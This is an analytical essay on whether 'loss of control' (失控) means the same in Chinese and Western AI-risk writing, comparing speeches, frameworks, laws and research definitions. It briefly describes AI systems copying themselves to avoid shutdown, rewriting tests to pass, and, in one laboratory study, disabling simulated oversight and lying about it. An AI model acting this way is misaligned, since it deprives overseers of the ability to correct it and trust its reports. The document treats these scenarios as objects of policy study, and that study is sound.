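# Whether "Loss of Control" Means the Same Thing in Chinese and Western Discussions of AI Risk

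## The question and who speaks for China on AI risk

Shikong (失控) is an ordinary Chinese word for losing control or being out of control. Chinese officials and scientists use it when discussing artificial intelligence (AI), and English translations usually render it as "loss of control". In English, AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, also use that phrase as a technical term for one of their central worries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of scientists, defines loss of control as scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

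China's leader now uses similar language. In *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* ("Planning ahead for and developing future industries"), a January speech to the Communist Party's Politburo, Xi (2026) told officials to prepare for "technological loss of control" (技术失控), along with ethical lapses and misuse of data. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, delivered in July, Xi (2026) called for AI to be "always under human control". Western scientists ask for much the same thing in similar words, but they and Xi may not fear the same event. In the January sentence, Xi did not say which technology might get out of control or who would lose control of it, and Chinese grammar did not require him to.

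### Four dangers under one phrase

At least four different dangers can go by the name of shikong or "loss of control".

In the escape sense, an AI system acts outside human control and resists or evades correction. For example, an office assistant program might learn that it will be shut down and copy itself to another machine to finish its work.

In the malfunction sense, loss of control means that a system fails, makes mistakes or behaves unpredictably without working against its overseers. A driverless taxi that stalls in the middle of a junction is out of control in this sense.

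The disorder sense concerns society, where AI could cause the state to lose control of public opinion or political authority. For example, a faked video of a failing bank could spread faster than censors can delete the copies, sending depositors to queue in the street. Chinese officials have worries of this kind. In September 2026 the minister of state security published an essay on six AI risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026).

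The final sense is proliferation, in which dangerous knowledge or capability spreads beyond the people meant to hold it. For example, a hobbyist might download a free model, remove its refusals and get instructions for attacking a waterworks.

In the bank and waterworks examples, the AI system may do exactly what its user asked, but a speaker can still describe such cases in terms of human control. When China's Commerce Ministry proposed export curbs on 23 AI technologies, its spokesperson cited the risk that non-state actors would misuse them to attack critical infrastructure, and then said that the curbs would help to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). An English reader who saw only that last phrase would probably think the danger was a rogue machine rather than people misusing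 the technology.

### What "meaning the same" could require

Two speakers might mean the same thing by "loss of control" in the sense that they define it the same way, count the same events as examples of it, or think it calls for the same remedies. They can agree on one of these and disagree on another.

Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, said in a 2022 speech that people had expected to lose control of robots only once machine intelligence approached their own, but that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". The translation comes from *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, in the newsletter logogram. Zhang was talking about how hard neural networks are to control. Four years later, after the release of many stronger models, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still finds that current systems lack the capabilities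 that would enable loss of control. The report treats loss of control as a future possibility, whereas Zhang said it had already happened. They define the term differently and need not disagree about what any particular machine can do.

Speakers can also agree about the danger but disagree about the remedy. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that China's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 includes a scenario in which future AI obtains outside resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. Researchers at the American developer Anthropic have warned of something similar. But when Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development in September 2026, Beijing rejected the idea.

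People with different worries about AI can also support the same measures, which may matter more for diplomacy. An official who worries about stalled taxis and one who worries about systems that evade their overseers would both have reason to support an off switch and a duty to report incidents. In the same month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for urgent communication on AI incidents (Khaleej Times, *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety*, 2026). Such a channel can work without the two sides agreeing on why AI is dangerous, but they need some agreement on which events justify a call.

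A speaker who endorses a remedy may still be unwilling to make the sacrifices it requires. What speakers mean by "loss of control", what they fear and what they will do are separate questions, and evidence on one is often weak evidence on the others.

### Misalignment and anquan

Misalignment is the English term for when a system pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers and users did not intend. If developers reward a coding assistant for passing tests, for example, it may learn to rewrite the tests. Western writers often discuss misalignment and loss of control together, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats misalignment as making loss of control more likely. But the report says a system must also be able to undermine human control, so people can still control a misaligned system with weak abilities. Loss of control can also happen without misalignment. *The 2026 Singapore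 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) allows that people could cause it by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems, which might then do exactly what their makers wanted. The definition of misalignment is also broad enough to include some ordinary errors, since nobody intends those either. This is one reason the escape and malfunction senses of "loss of control" are hard to separate in English as well as in Chinese.

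Anquan (安全) poses the opposite problem, because it can mean either "safety" or "security". In English, "safety" usually suggests protection from accidents, and "security" protection from enemies. Anquan covers both, and appears in the Chinese for "food safety" and "Ministry of State Security". Xinhua's English text of Xi's July speech uses "security", "secure" and "safety and security" where the Chinese wording, quoted in HK01's *習近平出席世界AI大會* (2026), has anquan each time. The translation "AI safety" makes readers think of laboratories and misalignment, while "AI security" suggests hackers, spies and perhaps the Party's hold on power. Concern for anquan can even be a reason to build AI faster. *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) cites a saying common in Party circles: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

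### How Chinese sources rank

An account of what "China" fears from AI depends on whose words are counted, because Chinese texts on AI differ greatly in how far they commit the state. The texts with the most authority tend to be the least specific about the danger.

Leaders' speeches and Party documents carry the most authority. Ministries take their direction from them, so a phrase in one of these texts gives officials a reason to work on an issue, though it rarely specifies what they should do. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a Party gathering that sets economic and social policy for five years, called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". Some observers expected the government to formalise its work on the most advanced systems, but Singer and Sheehan found that months passed without clear signs of an institution to do this. A minister's essay also carries authority, but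 it probably mostly reflects the minister's own department.

Binding rules are better evidence of what the state will make companies do. Their main author is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which began by managing internet content and, between 2020 and 2022, also became the dominant regulator of cybersecurity, data and algorithms. Its rules cover recommendation algorithms (2022), deepfakes and generative AI (both 2023) and labels on AI-generated content (2025). A leading purpose of these rules was to control information, and CAC teams that audit language models closely check answers to politically sensitive questions. Someone who read only the binding rules would conclude that the disorder sense of "loss of control" mattered most in Beijing.

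The order of signatures on the rules is also a clue to who holds power, since ministries sign in order of influence. The state's economic planning commission signed the generative AI rules second, behind the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. Drafts deserve less weight than final texts. In April 2023 the CAC proposed that developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all training data and outputs, which was effectively impossible. Scholars and companies objected, and the July version was milder. The Commerce Ministry's export curbs are also still a proposal.

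The next layer consists of standards and non-binding frameworks. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, has close ties to the CAC and writes the technical documents that show developers how to comply with its rules. The 2024 framework that includes the self-copying AI scenario (Framework 1.0) came out under the CAC's guidance, and a revision (Framework 2.0) followed in September 2025. Both are non-binding, so some of the plainest official Chinese language on AI escape is in documents that companies don't have to follow. Reuters, in the report carried by The Straits Times, took the frameworks and official statements to show that the authorities find the risk "serious enough to plan for". That seems a fair reading, though planning for the risk doesn't mean enforcing rules against it.

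State-linked institutes derive their authority from their ties to the government. The best known is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which started in February 2025 and describes itself as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts development before safety and calls the body a research network. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing bodies, with Tsinghua University at its centre, whose main function is to represent China abroad. Its leaders credibly claim government support, but the exact relationship is unclear. CnAISDA does not test models itself. Some member institutes do, for risks ranging from outputs that might harm China's national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals.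 Readers therefore cannot tell from the words "safety evaluation" on a Chinese institute's report which danger the institute examined.

Other institutes work on the vocabulary. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* that a Tsinghua centre and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of dialogue since 2019 and have each issued three reports on AI terms.

Individual scientists speak most explicitly about AI risk, but it is hardest to tell whom they speak for. logogram explains that prudent experts avoid contradicting Party guidelines and that a prominent one may sometimes repeat a message on instruction. Where the leadership has not yet settled on a position, however, experts can speak fairly freely. This openness is of some use to the Party, because academics are a main channel through which policy ideas reach senior officials. Before late 2022, "AI safety"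 in China mostly meant control of content. Senior academics with government connections then began to speak of catastrophic risks, including loss of human control. A scientist's warning may therefore be an early sign of policy, a private opinion or a message repeated on instruction, and outsiders often cannot tell which. It is unlikely to be staged for foreigners, since most of the statements logogram collected are in Chinese, many of them from speeches to domestic audiences. Scientists may also have a personal interest in the subject. Zhang Bo, for example, is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products.

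Sixteen Chinese companies announced safety commitments around the time of DeepSeek-R1's release in early 2025, and these closely resembled the pledges that firms from around the world had made in Seoul the year before. The companies say little about actual incidents. When outside researchers reported in October 2026 that agents linked to Tencent had been seeking information from a map app, the company conceded "unintended web-browsing behavior" but denied deliberate targeting. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP, in a report carried by Khaleej Times, that Chinese labs are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". Their lack of disclosure is therefore poor evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

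### The Western side

The West has no single voice to compare with these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says expert opinion on how likely loss of control is "varies greatly", and politicians disagree even more. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a vastly more capable superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wanted to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. Days earlier, Trump had opposed "any form of globalist regulation" while conceding that "we have to watch it". All three views appear in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's word for AI). The agreement in the headline uses "human control" in yet another sense, that people must take part in military decisions involving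 AI. The US treasury secretary described the agreement on television, but neither government put it in a written statement after the talks.

Much therefore depends on who is compared with whom. Comparing Xi, a head of state, with a Western computer scientist can make differences of office look like differences of culture. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports a clear contrast between the two presidents in Shenzhen in November, when Xi asked that AI remain under human control and Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. There is more common ground among scientists. Tsinghua AIR's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) describes a meeting in London that April where leading Chinese and Western researchers, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, drew up and signed a joint statement. The statement concerned loss of control in the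 sense of proliferation, specifically the spread of AI tools for cyberattack and biological misuse, rather than AI escaping human control.

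## What "loss of control" means in English-language AI risk writing

Western researchers also signed the London statement, so English speakers too can use "loss of control" for the spread of dangerous tools. No standard English definition settles whether they should. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, searched research papers, bills and policy reports for a common definition and found none (*The Loss of Control Playbook*, 2025). They then looked at how other safety-critical industries use the phrase. Car-safety regulators use it for a vehicle that swings off its driver's intended path. In aviation it can mean an aircraft that leaves its flight path, and in the nuclear industry either a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl, or a missing radioactive source. None of these involves a machine that resists its operators.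 An English speaker from outside AI safety research would probably at first understand the phrase in something close to the malfunction sense, and would have to learn the escape sense as jargon.

### The scientists' definition and its revision

The closest thing to a standard wording comes from the first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), which uses "loss of control" for cases where general-purpose AI ends up "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reproduces this wording in its survey of the field.

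Each part of that sentence excludes some cases. "General-purpose" describes systems that can do many kinds of task, such as chatbots, so a driverless taxi with ordinary driving software doesn't qualify even if it malfunctions. "Anyone's" excludes a model that a gang steals and runs on its own servers, because the gang controls it even though the developer no longer does. It also excludes most of the danger in the London statement, since a criminal with an AI hacking tool is usually in control of it. "No clear path" excludes an outage that engineers know how to fix.

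The 2026 edition changed the last part to require that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The two versions classify some cases differently. Suppose copies of an AI agent spread to thousands of rented servers and nobody knows how to find them all. On the first day there is no clear path to regaining control, so the case meets the 2025 wording. If an engineer finds a flaw two weeks later that lets her delete every copy in an afternoon, the case never met the 2026 wording. Now suppose that the only remedy is to switch off every data centre on a continent for a month. The path is clear, so the 2025 wording arguably excludes the case, but the 2026 wording includes it because recovery would be extremely costly. An official deciding whether an incident justifies a call to a foreign government would find the 2025 test easier to apply, because it depends on what people know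 during the crisis, while the 2026 test depends on what recovery takes, which they may learn only afterwards.

The new wording hasn't replaced the old one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out six months after the 2026 edition, still uses the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, warned of an "irreversible loss of human control". The word "irreversible" would be redundant if loss of control were irreversible by definition, so the phrase allows for losses that people can undo.

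*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the 2026 definition and uses its two halves to separate incidents where people can regain control at extreme cost from those where they can never regain it. The paper's stated reason for preferring this definition is that it limits the term to catastrophic or existential risks. That seems to read too much into the definition, because control can be extremely costly or impossible to regain without the harm being catastrophic. As the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* pointed out, computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly, and the internet has not collapsed as a result.

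### Active and passive loss

The first edition also distinguished active from passive loss of control. In active loss, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In passive loss, people stop exercising meaningful oversight. They may trust the system too much, find its decisions too fast and opaque to follow, or hand over decisions because their competitors have. For example, a hospital might let software allocate its beds. The staff check every decision at first, then only a sample, and after five years nobody on the ward remembers how to do the job by hand, even though the software has never resisted their control.

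An "active" loss of control can start with a person rather than the AI system. Both editions say that someone could design or instruct a system to undermine control, out of malice or a belief that people should have less control over AI. This makes the escape sense harder to separate from misuse.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reduces passive loss of control to a footnote, which refers readers to a section on human autonomy for partly similar scenarios. That section cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. In another study, clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. Some researchers argue that declining skills could eventually leave people unable to oversee AI in critical sectors, but the report calls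 such society-wide effects "highly speculative".

The main section covers only active loss of control, which it distinguishes from the unintended outputs that AI systems already produce. Active loss would require three things: a system able to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. The setting depends on people, who decide whether a system can open accounts, run code or rent computing power. In one laboratory study, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. The report treats this as an early sign of a relevant capability. It wasn't a loss of control, because the researchers were in charge throughout.

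The Singapore Consensus, by contrast, defines loss of control to include both passive and active loss. Under that definition, a warning that officials rely too heavily on AI advice could count as a warning about loss of control, but a reader who knew only the 2026 report's main section would put it in a different category.

### Laws and policy reports

Legal definitions tend to be broader. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act, covers risks from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, loss of control is one of four risks that providers must always assess under the Code. Losing any one of the three abilities is enough, and the word "reliably" means that a model that ignores one shutdown command in a hundred could qualify.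 The Code lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the origins from which the risk "may" emerge, but doesn't require any of them. Stix and colleagues point out that the wording doesn't imply that the loss is irreversible. But the definition appears in a list of systemic risks, meaning risks with large-scale effects, so a developer could reasonably argue that it excludes a brief fault in one office.

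California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, uses "loss of control" in two places without defining it (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an archive of AI laws). The first is a finding that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", with hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the examples. Hacking and biological attacks are malicious uses, which suggests the legislators thought of loss of control as a malfunction.

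The second place is the rule that developers of the largest models must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. One kind of incident is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", even if only one person is injured. Like shikong in Xi's January speech, the English phrase doesn't specify who loses control. A separate item covers models that deceive their developers to subvert monitoring, so the law doesn't seem to treat deception as part of loss of control.

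The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" is closer to the escape sense, since it covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". This clause specifies who loses control, but it applies only when a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. The threshold for the loss of control that developers must report is much lower.

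A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress in 2025 defines loss of control more broadly. Its definition, which Stix and colleagues reproduce, lists seven behaviours joined by "or". One is that a system "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms", which matches the escape sense. Another is that it "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which describes an ordinary bug. The last is unpredictable behaviour "so as to be harmful to humanity". Grammatically, this condition applies only to the last item, though a court might apply it to the whole list. If it applies only to the last item, the laboratory models that disabled simulated oversight would meet the bill's definition, although they don't meet the scientists'.

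Policy researchers have put more weight on oversight. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as situations where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Oversight usually means less than control. A supervisor who watches a machine on a screen has oversight of it, but she needs a working switch to control it. Under RAND's definition, control can be lost without the AI resisting, for example because the supervisor looked away, and the consequences need only be potentially catastrophic. Somani and colleagues also found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and they recommend that governments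 agree on a shared definition.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines loss of control more broadly in its introduction than in its executive summary. The introduction describes it as a state in which an AI system "diverges from authorized constraints". The executive summary adds that the divergence must leave the human operator unable to "prevent, constrain, or revert" the unwanted results. An AI assistant that opens a forbidden folder is out of control by the first definition, but not by the second if the operator can close the folder and undo the changes.

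British officials have used similar language about escape. A House of Lords Library briefing cites a warning by the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". The briefing concerns a parliamentary question about how the government would keep AI development "safe and controllable". Both words also appear in China's official formula that AI be "safe, reliable and controllable", but their use in a British question doesn't suggest Chinese influence.

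### What people would lose

Most of these definitions take the word "control" for granted. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that even writers who discuss the risk at length often don't say what control is or what exactly people would lose. The complaint is largely fair, though the first *International AI Safety Report* did define control of an AI system, as the ability to oversee it and to adjust or halt it if it acts in unwanted ways. Chin and colleagues think people ultimately care more about control of their own affairs, since a farmer who can't cook will stay hungry even after a great harvest.

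They define control as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals" that are not already certain to be met, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of such states. A person, a company, a government or humanity as a whole can set one.

Control in this sense has four requirements, illustrated here by a city's water supply. The city must be able to choose a goal, such as clean water in every tap, and to change it later. It needs a working control loop, in which sensors measure the water, a person or machine decides what to do, and pumps and valves carry out the decision. It also needs enough capacity to deal with whatever goes wrong, which Chin and colleagues call "requisite variety", a term from the study of control systems. A treatment works that can remove only one pollutant lacks requisite variety. Finally, the parts of the system must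 work toward roughly the same goal, which a contractor may not do if the city pays it by the litre regardless of quality.

People can lose control if any of the four fails. If a faulty AI system feeds the waterworks false sensor readings, the city can lose control of its water even though the AI system hasn't gained control of anything. This is the paper's main departure from the usual view that control passes from people to machines. Chin and colleagues also hold that control comes at different levels and is relative to whoever has it, so an engineer may lose control of a valve while the city keeps control of its supply. They conclude that the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time, in systems far below superintelligence. In these terms, Zhang Bo's 2022 statement that people had already lost control would be unremarkable.

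The disorder sense fits too. Chin and colleagues include governments in their examples of who can be "in control", and a government that can no longer keep public order because of a flood of faked videos cannot achieve one of its goals. The paper doesn't discuss Chinese usage, but under its definition a Chinese official could correctly describe that situation in English as loss of control. Because the definition is so broad, an official who hears that a city has "lost control" would still have to ask at what level to know how worried to be.

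Barrett and colleagues reach a similarly broad result using STAMP, a method that safety engineers developed for industries where failures can kill. It models an organisation and its machines as a controller that keeps a process within safety limits. The controller loses control when the process leaves those limits, which can happen even if every component works as designed. Their worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats, rather than a rogue superintelligence. They leave open whether the method would work for AI systems at or above human level, and they don't try to address misalignment.

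The other writers they survey use the phrase for different scenarios. Some picture a powerful misaligned system breaking out of a laboratory, others a slow transfer of power as society comes to depend on AI, and others the failures of present-day systems. These writers also disagree about whether losing control is itself a harm. The more common view is that it is a dangerous condition that may or may not lead to harm, like falling asleep at the wheel on an empty road. A minority treat it as a psychological harm in its own right.

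Company policies also vary. Chin and colleagues report that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, treats loss of control as one of two main categories of AI risk, alongside malicious use, and measures deception and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Google DeepMind's policy focuses on models that could undermine human control. Evidence about "loss of control" can therefore range from a chatbot flattering users to a model sabotaging its monitors, depending on the company's policy.

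### From takeover to any failure of oversight

The table compares the wording of the main definitions. It adds the definition from the Gladstone Action Plan, a 2024 policy document: a future AI becomes so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". Stix and colleagues also reproduce this definition.

| Definition | Who loses control? | Of what? | Must the AI act against humans? | Must the loss be irreversible? | Does a single bounded incident count? |
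|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone Action Plan | All humans | A future AI's impact | In effect, yes ("escapes") | In effect, yes | No |
| First *International AI Safety Report* (2025) | Everyone | General-purpose AI systems | No | No, but no clear way back | Only if there is no clear way back |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Everyone | General-purpose AI systems | Not in the definition, but yes in the section's scenarios | No, if recovery is extremely costly | Only if recovery is extremely costly |
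| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Humans | Advanced AI systems | No | No, but no clear way back | Only if there is no clear way back |
| Institute for Security and Technology, long version | The human operator | An AI system and its results | No | The operator cannot undo the results | Possibly |
| Somani and colleagues | Human overseers | An autonomous, general-purpose AI | No | No | Yes, if potentially catastrophic |
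| EU Code of Practice | Humans | A model | No | No | Possibly, if the risk is systemic |
| California SB 53, incident reports | Not stated | A frontier model | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, if someone dies or is injured |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Designers or operators | An AI system | No | No | Yes |
| Barrett and colleagues | Whoever or whatever controls the process | A process with safety limits | No | No | Yes |
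| Chin and colleagues | Any person or group with goals | The ability to set and achieve those goals | No | No | Yes |

The most surprising column shows that hardly any of these definitions require the AI to act against humans. Most people in AI safety picture an AI resisting humans when they hear "loss of control", and the best-known scenarios feature such resistance. The escape sense is therefore the typical example of loss of control in English, rather than its definition. As a result, two people can accept the same sentence while one thinks of an AI system that copies itself to avoid deletion and the other thinks of an operator who stopped paying attention.

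Stix and colleagues try to put such cases on one scale, based on how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. The mildest cases, which they call "deviation", cause some harm or inconvenience but fall below the economic threshold that the US government uses for national-level emergencies. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on this scale, using economic impact as a rough measure, and left out gradual human disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain.

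They also say that either misalignment or a "pure malfunction" (one without misalignment) could cause a loss of control. Malfunction is only a possible cause here, so not every malfunction counts as a loss of control. But an engineer who works only on faults, and never thinks about machines with aims of their own, may still be working on loss of control as these specialists understand it.

In its narrow sense, "loss of control" means a takeover by a misaligned system that nobody can reverse, but the phrase is also used broadly for almost any failure to keep an AI system within its limits. Translating *shikong* as "loss of control" in a Chinese text about faulty software is consistent with the Senate bill's usage, but a reader who learned the term from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* will think the text warns of something much worse.

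## What shikong and "controllable" mean in Chinese

Shikong (失控) combines shi (失), "to lose", with kong (控), short for kongzhi (控制), "control". Chinese Notes, an online dictionary, lists it as a verb meaning "to go out of control", so translating it as "loss of control" often turns a Chinese verb into an English noun phrase.

The subject of *shikong* is usually the thing that is out of control. Example sentences in the bilingual dictionary iCIBA include a runaway car that hits an elderly couple and a rocket that falls to earth soon after lift-off. Its entry for *out of control* adds a forest fire, and the same entry in WordUp, for learners in Taiwan, has a small argument that turns into a shouting match and house prices that have risen for two years. None of these sentences mentions anyone who lost control. The car presumably had a driver, but it's hard to say whether anyone ever controlled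 the house prices. These are teaching examples rather than news or official prose, but they show what the grammar allows. In a news story, the subject could also be an epidemic (疫情失控) or public opinion (舆论失控).

The English phrase "out of control" works much the same way. "Loss of control" differs because it suggests that somebody had control beforehand. A forest fire can be out of control from its first hour, but it would be odd to ask who lost control of it.

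People can also be the subject of shikong. iCIBA's example is a man with a terrible temper who sometimes "completely" loses control, meaning control of himself. So the noun before the verb can be either the thing that escapes control or the person who loses it, and the reader must tell which from the noun's meaning.

To name both the person who loses control and the thing they lose control of, a Chinese writer needs a longer construction, which iCIBA gives as 失去对…的控制, "to lose control of…". The person goes in front and the thing goes in the gap. Translators of the short form have to choose a reading. For example, Xi's January phrase jishu shikong (技术失控) could be "technology going out of control", "technical loss of control" or "loss of control over technology". The last could even describe a state whose technology has leaked to a rival.

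### The Tsinghua definition

Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, tried to define shikong for AI in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)*, from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). CISS works on AI terms with the Brookings Institution. The entry is in Chinese and English, headed 失控 and "Loss of control". Li dated it 28 December 2025, and CISS put it online the following month.

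Li begins by saying that Chinese literature does not yet have a definition of shikong in the context of AI. The English version softens this to "no established definition". In Framework 2.0, published three months earlier, officials repeatedly used a word that, on Li's account, nobody had defined.

He therefore starts from the general meaning. Shikong is the opposite of control, so anything that falls short of control is shikong. Control requires the ability to assess a thing clearly and accurately and to correct its course, according to a work on command and control technology that Li cites. By that demanding standard, an engineer who can't explain why a neural network gives the answers it does arguably lacks control before the network has done anything wrong. This is close to what Zhang Bo meant in 2022 when he said that people had already lost control.

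Li then separates two dimensions of the word. The first is that a thing cannot run according to established rules or human wishes, and the second is that humans lose the ability to operate and manage it. A lift that sticks between floors is an example of the first, even if an engineer can restart it from the control panel. A lift that runs perfectly is an example of the second if its owners have lost the only key to the panel. The Chinese text specifies that the "thing" may be a person or a machine, while the English text has only "a system".

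Under Li's proposed definition, a failure in either dimension is enough for an AI system to be out of control. Either the system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or humans cannot effectively oversee its operation and intervene in it. Unlike Li's general account, the definition doesn't mention "established rules", so an AI system that breaks a rule because its user wants it to would be out of control under the general account, but not necessarily under the definition.

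Li cites Framework 2.0's scenario of an AI that copies itself and competes with humans for control as a reference for the definition, which covers much more. He also gives two narrower types of shikong. "Behavioral loss of control", which he takes from a Chinese white paper on AI agents, means that an agent leaves its preset path, with unpredictable physical consequences. The possible causes are a mismatch in the agent's objectives ("misalignment" in the English), a failure to manage resources, and drift as the system evolves. A warehouse robot that drives into a shelf because it ran out of memory would count, even though its objectives are fine.

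The other type, from Framework 2.0, is shikong of knowledge and capabilities relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, in the sense of proliferation. It fits Li's definition awkwardly because the definition refers to "human-intended objectives" without specifying which human. If an extremist gets a recipe for a nerve agent from a chatbot, the chatbot has done what the extremist intended but not what its developer intended, so the case counts as shikong only if the developer's intentions are the ones that matter.

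### The analogy with armed groups

Li also borrows two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group outside its own army. Under the "overall control" test, the state must organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, as well as fund, train, equip or support it. The "effective control" test applies to particular acts and requires proof that the state gave direct orders for them. Li suggests that both tests could apply by analogy, with "the AI system" in place of the armed group.

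Suppose a travel company builds and runs an AI agent and sets its tasks, and the agent buys 400 unrequested train tickets. The company has overall control of the agent, but it did not have effective control of the purchase, because nobody ordered it. By the stricter test of effective control, most of what an autonomous agent does is outside human control, since companies use agents to avoid ordering every step. Li doesn't choose between the tests. A chart in his entry puts "loss of control" and "absolute control" at opposite ends of a scale, which suggests that control comes in degrees, but he doesn't say where on the scale shikong begins.

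Another weakness of the analogy is that lawyers apply these tests after the event to decide whether a state is responsible, and a lack of control counts in the state's favour. With AI, the lack of control is itself the danger. If a developer could avoid blame by showing that it gave no direct order, it would have a reason to supervise its agents less. Both tests also leave out whether the state could have stopped the act, although the ability to intervene is half of Li's definition.

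### How much the "or" lets in

Li joins his two conditions with "or", so the definition covers any system that pursues the wrong objectives or that people cannot correct. A translation program that keeps getting Korean honorifics wrong qualifies even if its makers can fix it in an hour. So does a program that balances a power grid flawlessly but that no engineer can override. Joining the conditions with "and" would limit the definition to systems that meet both, which would be close to the escape sense.

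Li probably meant the condition about objectives to cover ordinary slips as well as misaligned systems. A stricter reading is possible, because the Chinese word for "objectives", mubiao (目标), refers to goals, and a program that gets honorifics wrong still has the goal of translating. On that reading, the condition would cover only misaligned systems. But Li says that shikong typically appears as "abnormal operations or behaviors", and a failure to manage resources has little to do with a system's goals.

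The "or" also appears in English. The *safety security framework*, an example policy for AI developers from METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, describes loss of control as behaviour that could "circumvent human oversight or pursue unintended objectives", but adds a condition about the scale of the consequences. Many of the English definitions have a similar condition, such as extremely costly recovery in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* or potentially catastrophic consequences in RAND's report. Li's definition has no condition about severity, scale or permanence, which widens it more than the "or" does.

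Li's definition covers the escape and malfunction senses but not the disorder sense. Under it, a video generator that does what its user wants, and that its operator can switch off, is not out of control, even if its videos lead to disorder in the streets. His definition is therefore wider than most of those that English-speaking specialists use, and about as wide as the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which counts a system that behaves contrary to its programming. It is narrower than Chin and colleagues' account, which allows for the disorder sense.

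The definition is one scholar's proposal in a university glossary, and it doesn't bind any ministry. It is better evidence of how an informed Chinese lawyer understands the official vocabulary than of what officials meant by it.

### Controllable by whom?

Kekong (可控), the word for "controllable" in the official formula, combines ke (可), "can be", with the same kong as in shikong. Like shikong, it can be used without saying who does the controlling. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that kekong has been a constant theme in Chinese AI policy, but the meaning of control "can vary widely". It may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, as well as to human control of machines.

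Kekong comes closest to being the opposite of shikong when it refers to human control of a system. Framework 2.0, as Tsinghua CISS quotes it, includes a principle that AI technology should evolve in a "safe, reliable, and controllable manner", that people should strictly prevent shikong risks, and that AI should always remain under human control. The three parts of this principle are clearly meant to support one another.

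Kekong and shikong aren't exact opposites. Kekong describes what people can do, whereas shikong describes something going wrong. A lorry with good brakes is controllable, but it is out of control if the driver falls asleep on a hill. A lorry without brakes is uncontrollable (bukekong, 不可控) even while it is parked on level ground. A regulator who wants AI to be kekong can check for an off switch before a company releases its model, but one concerned only with shikong could wait for an incident.

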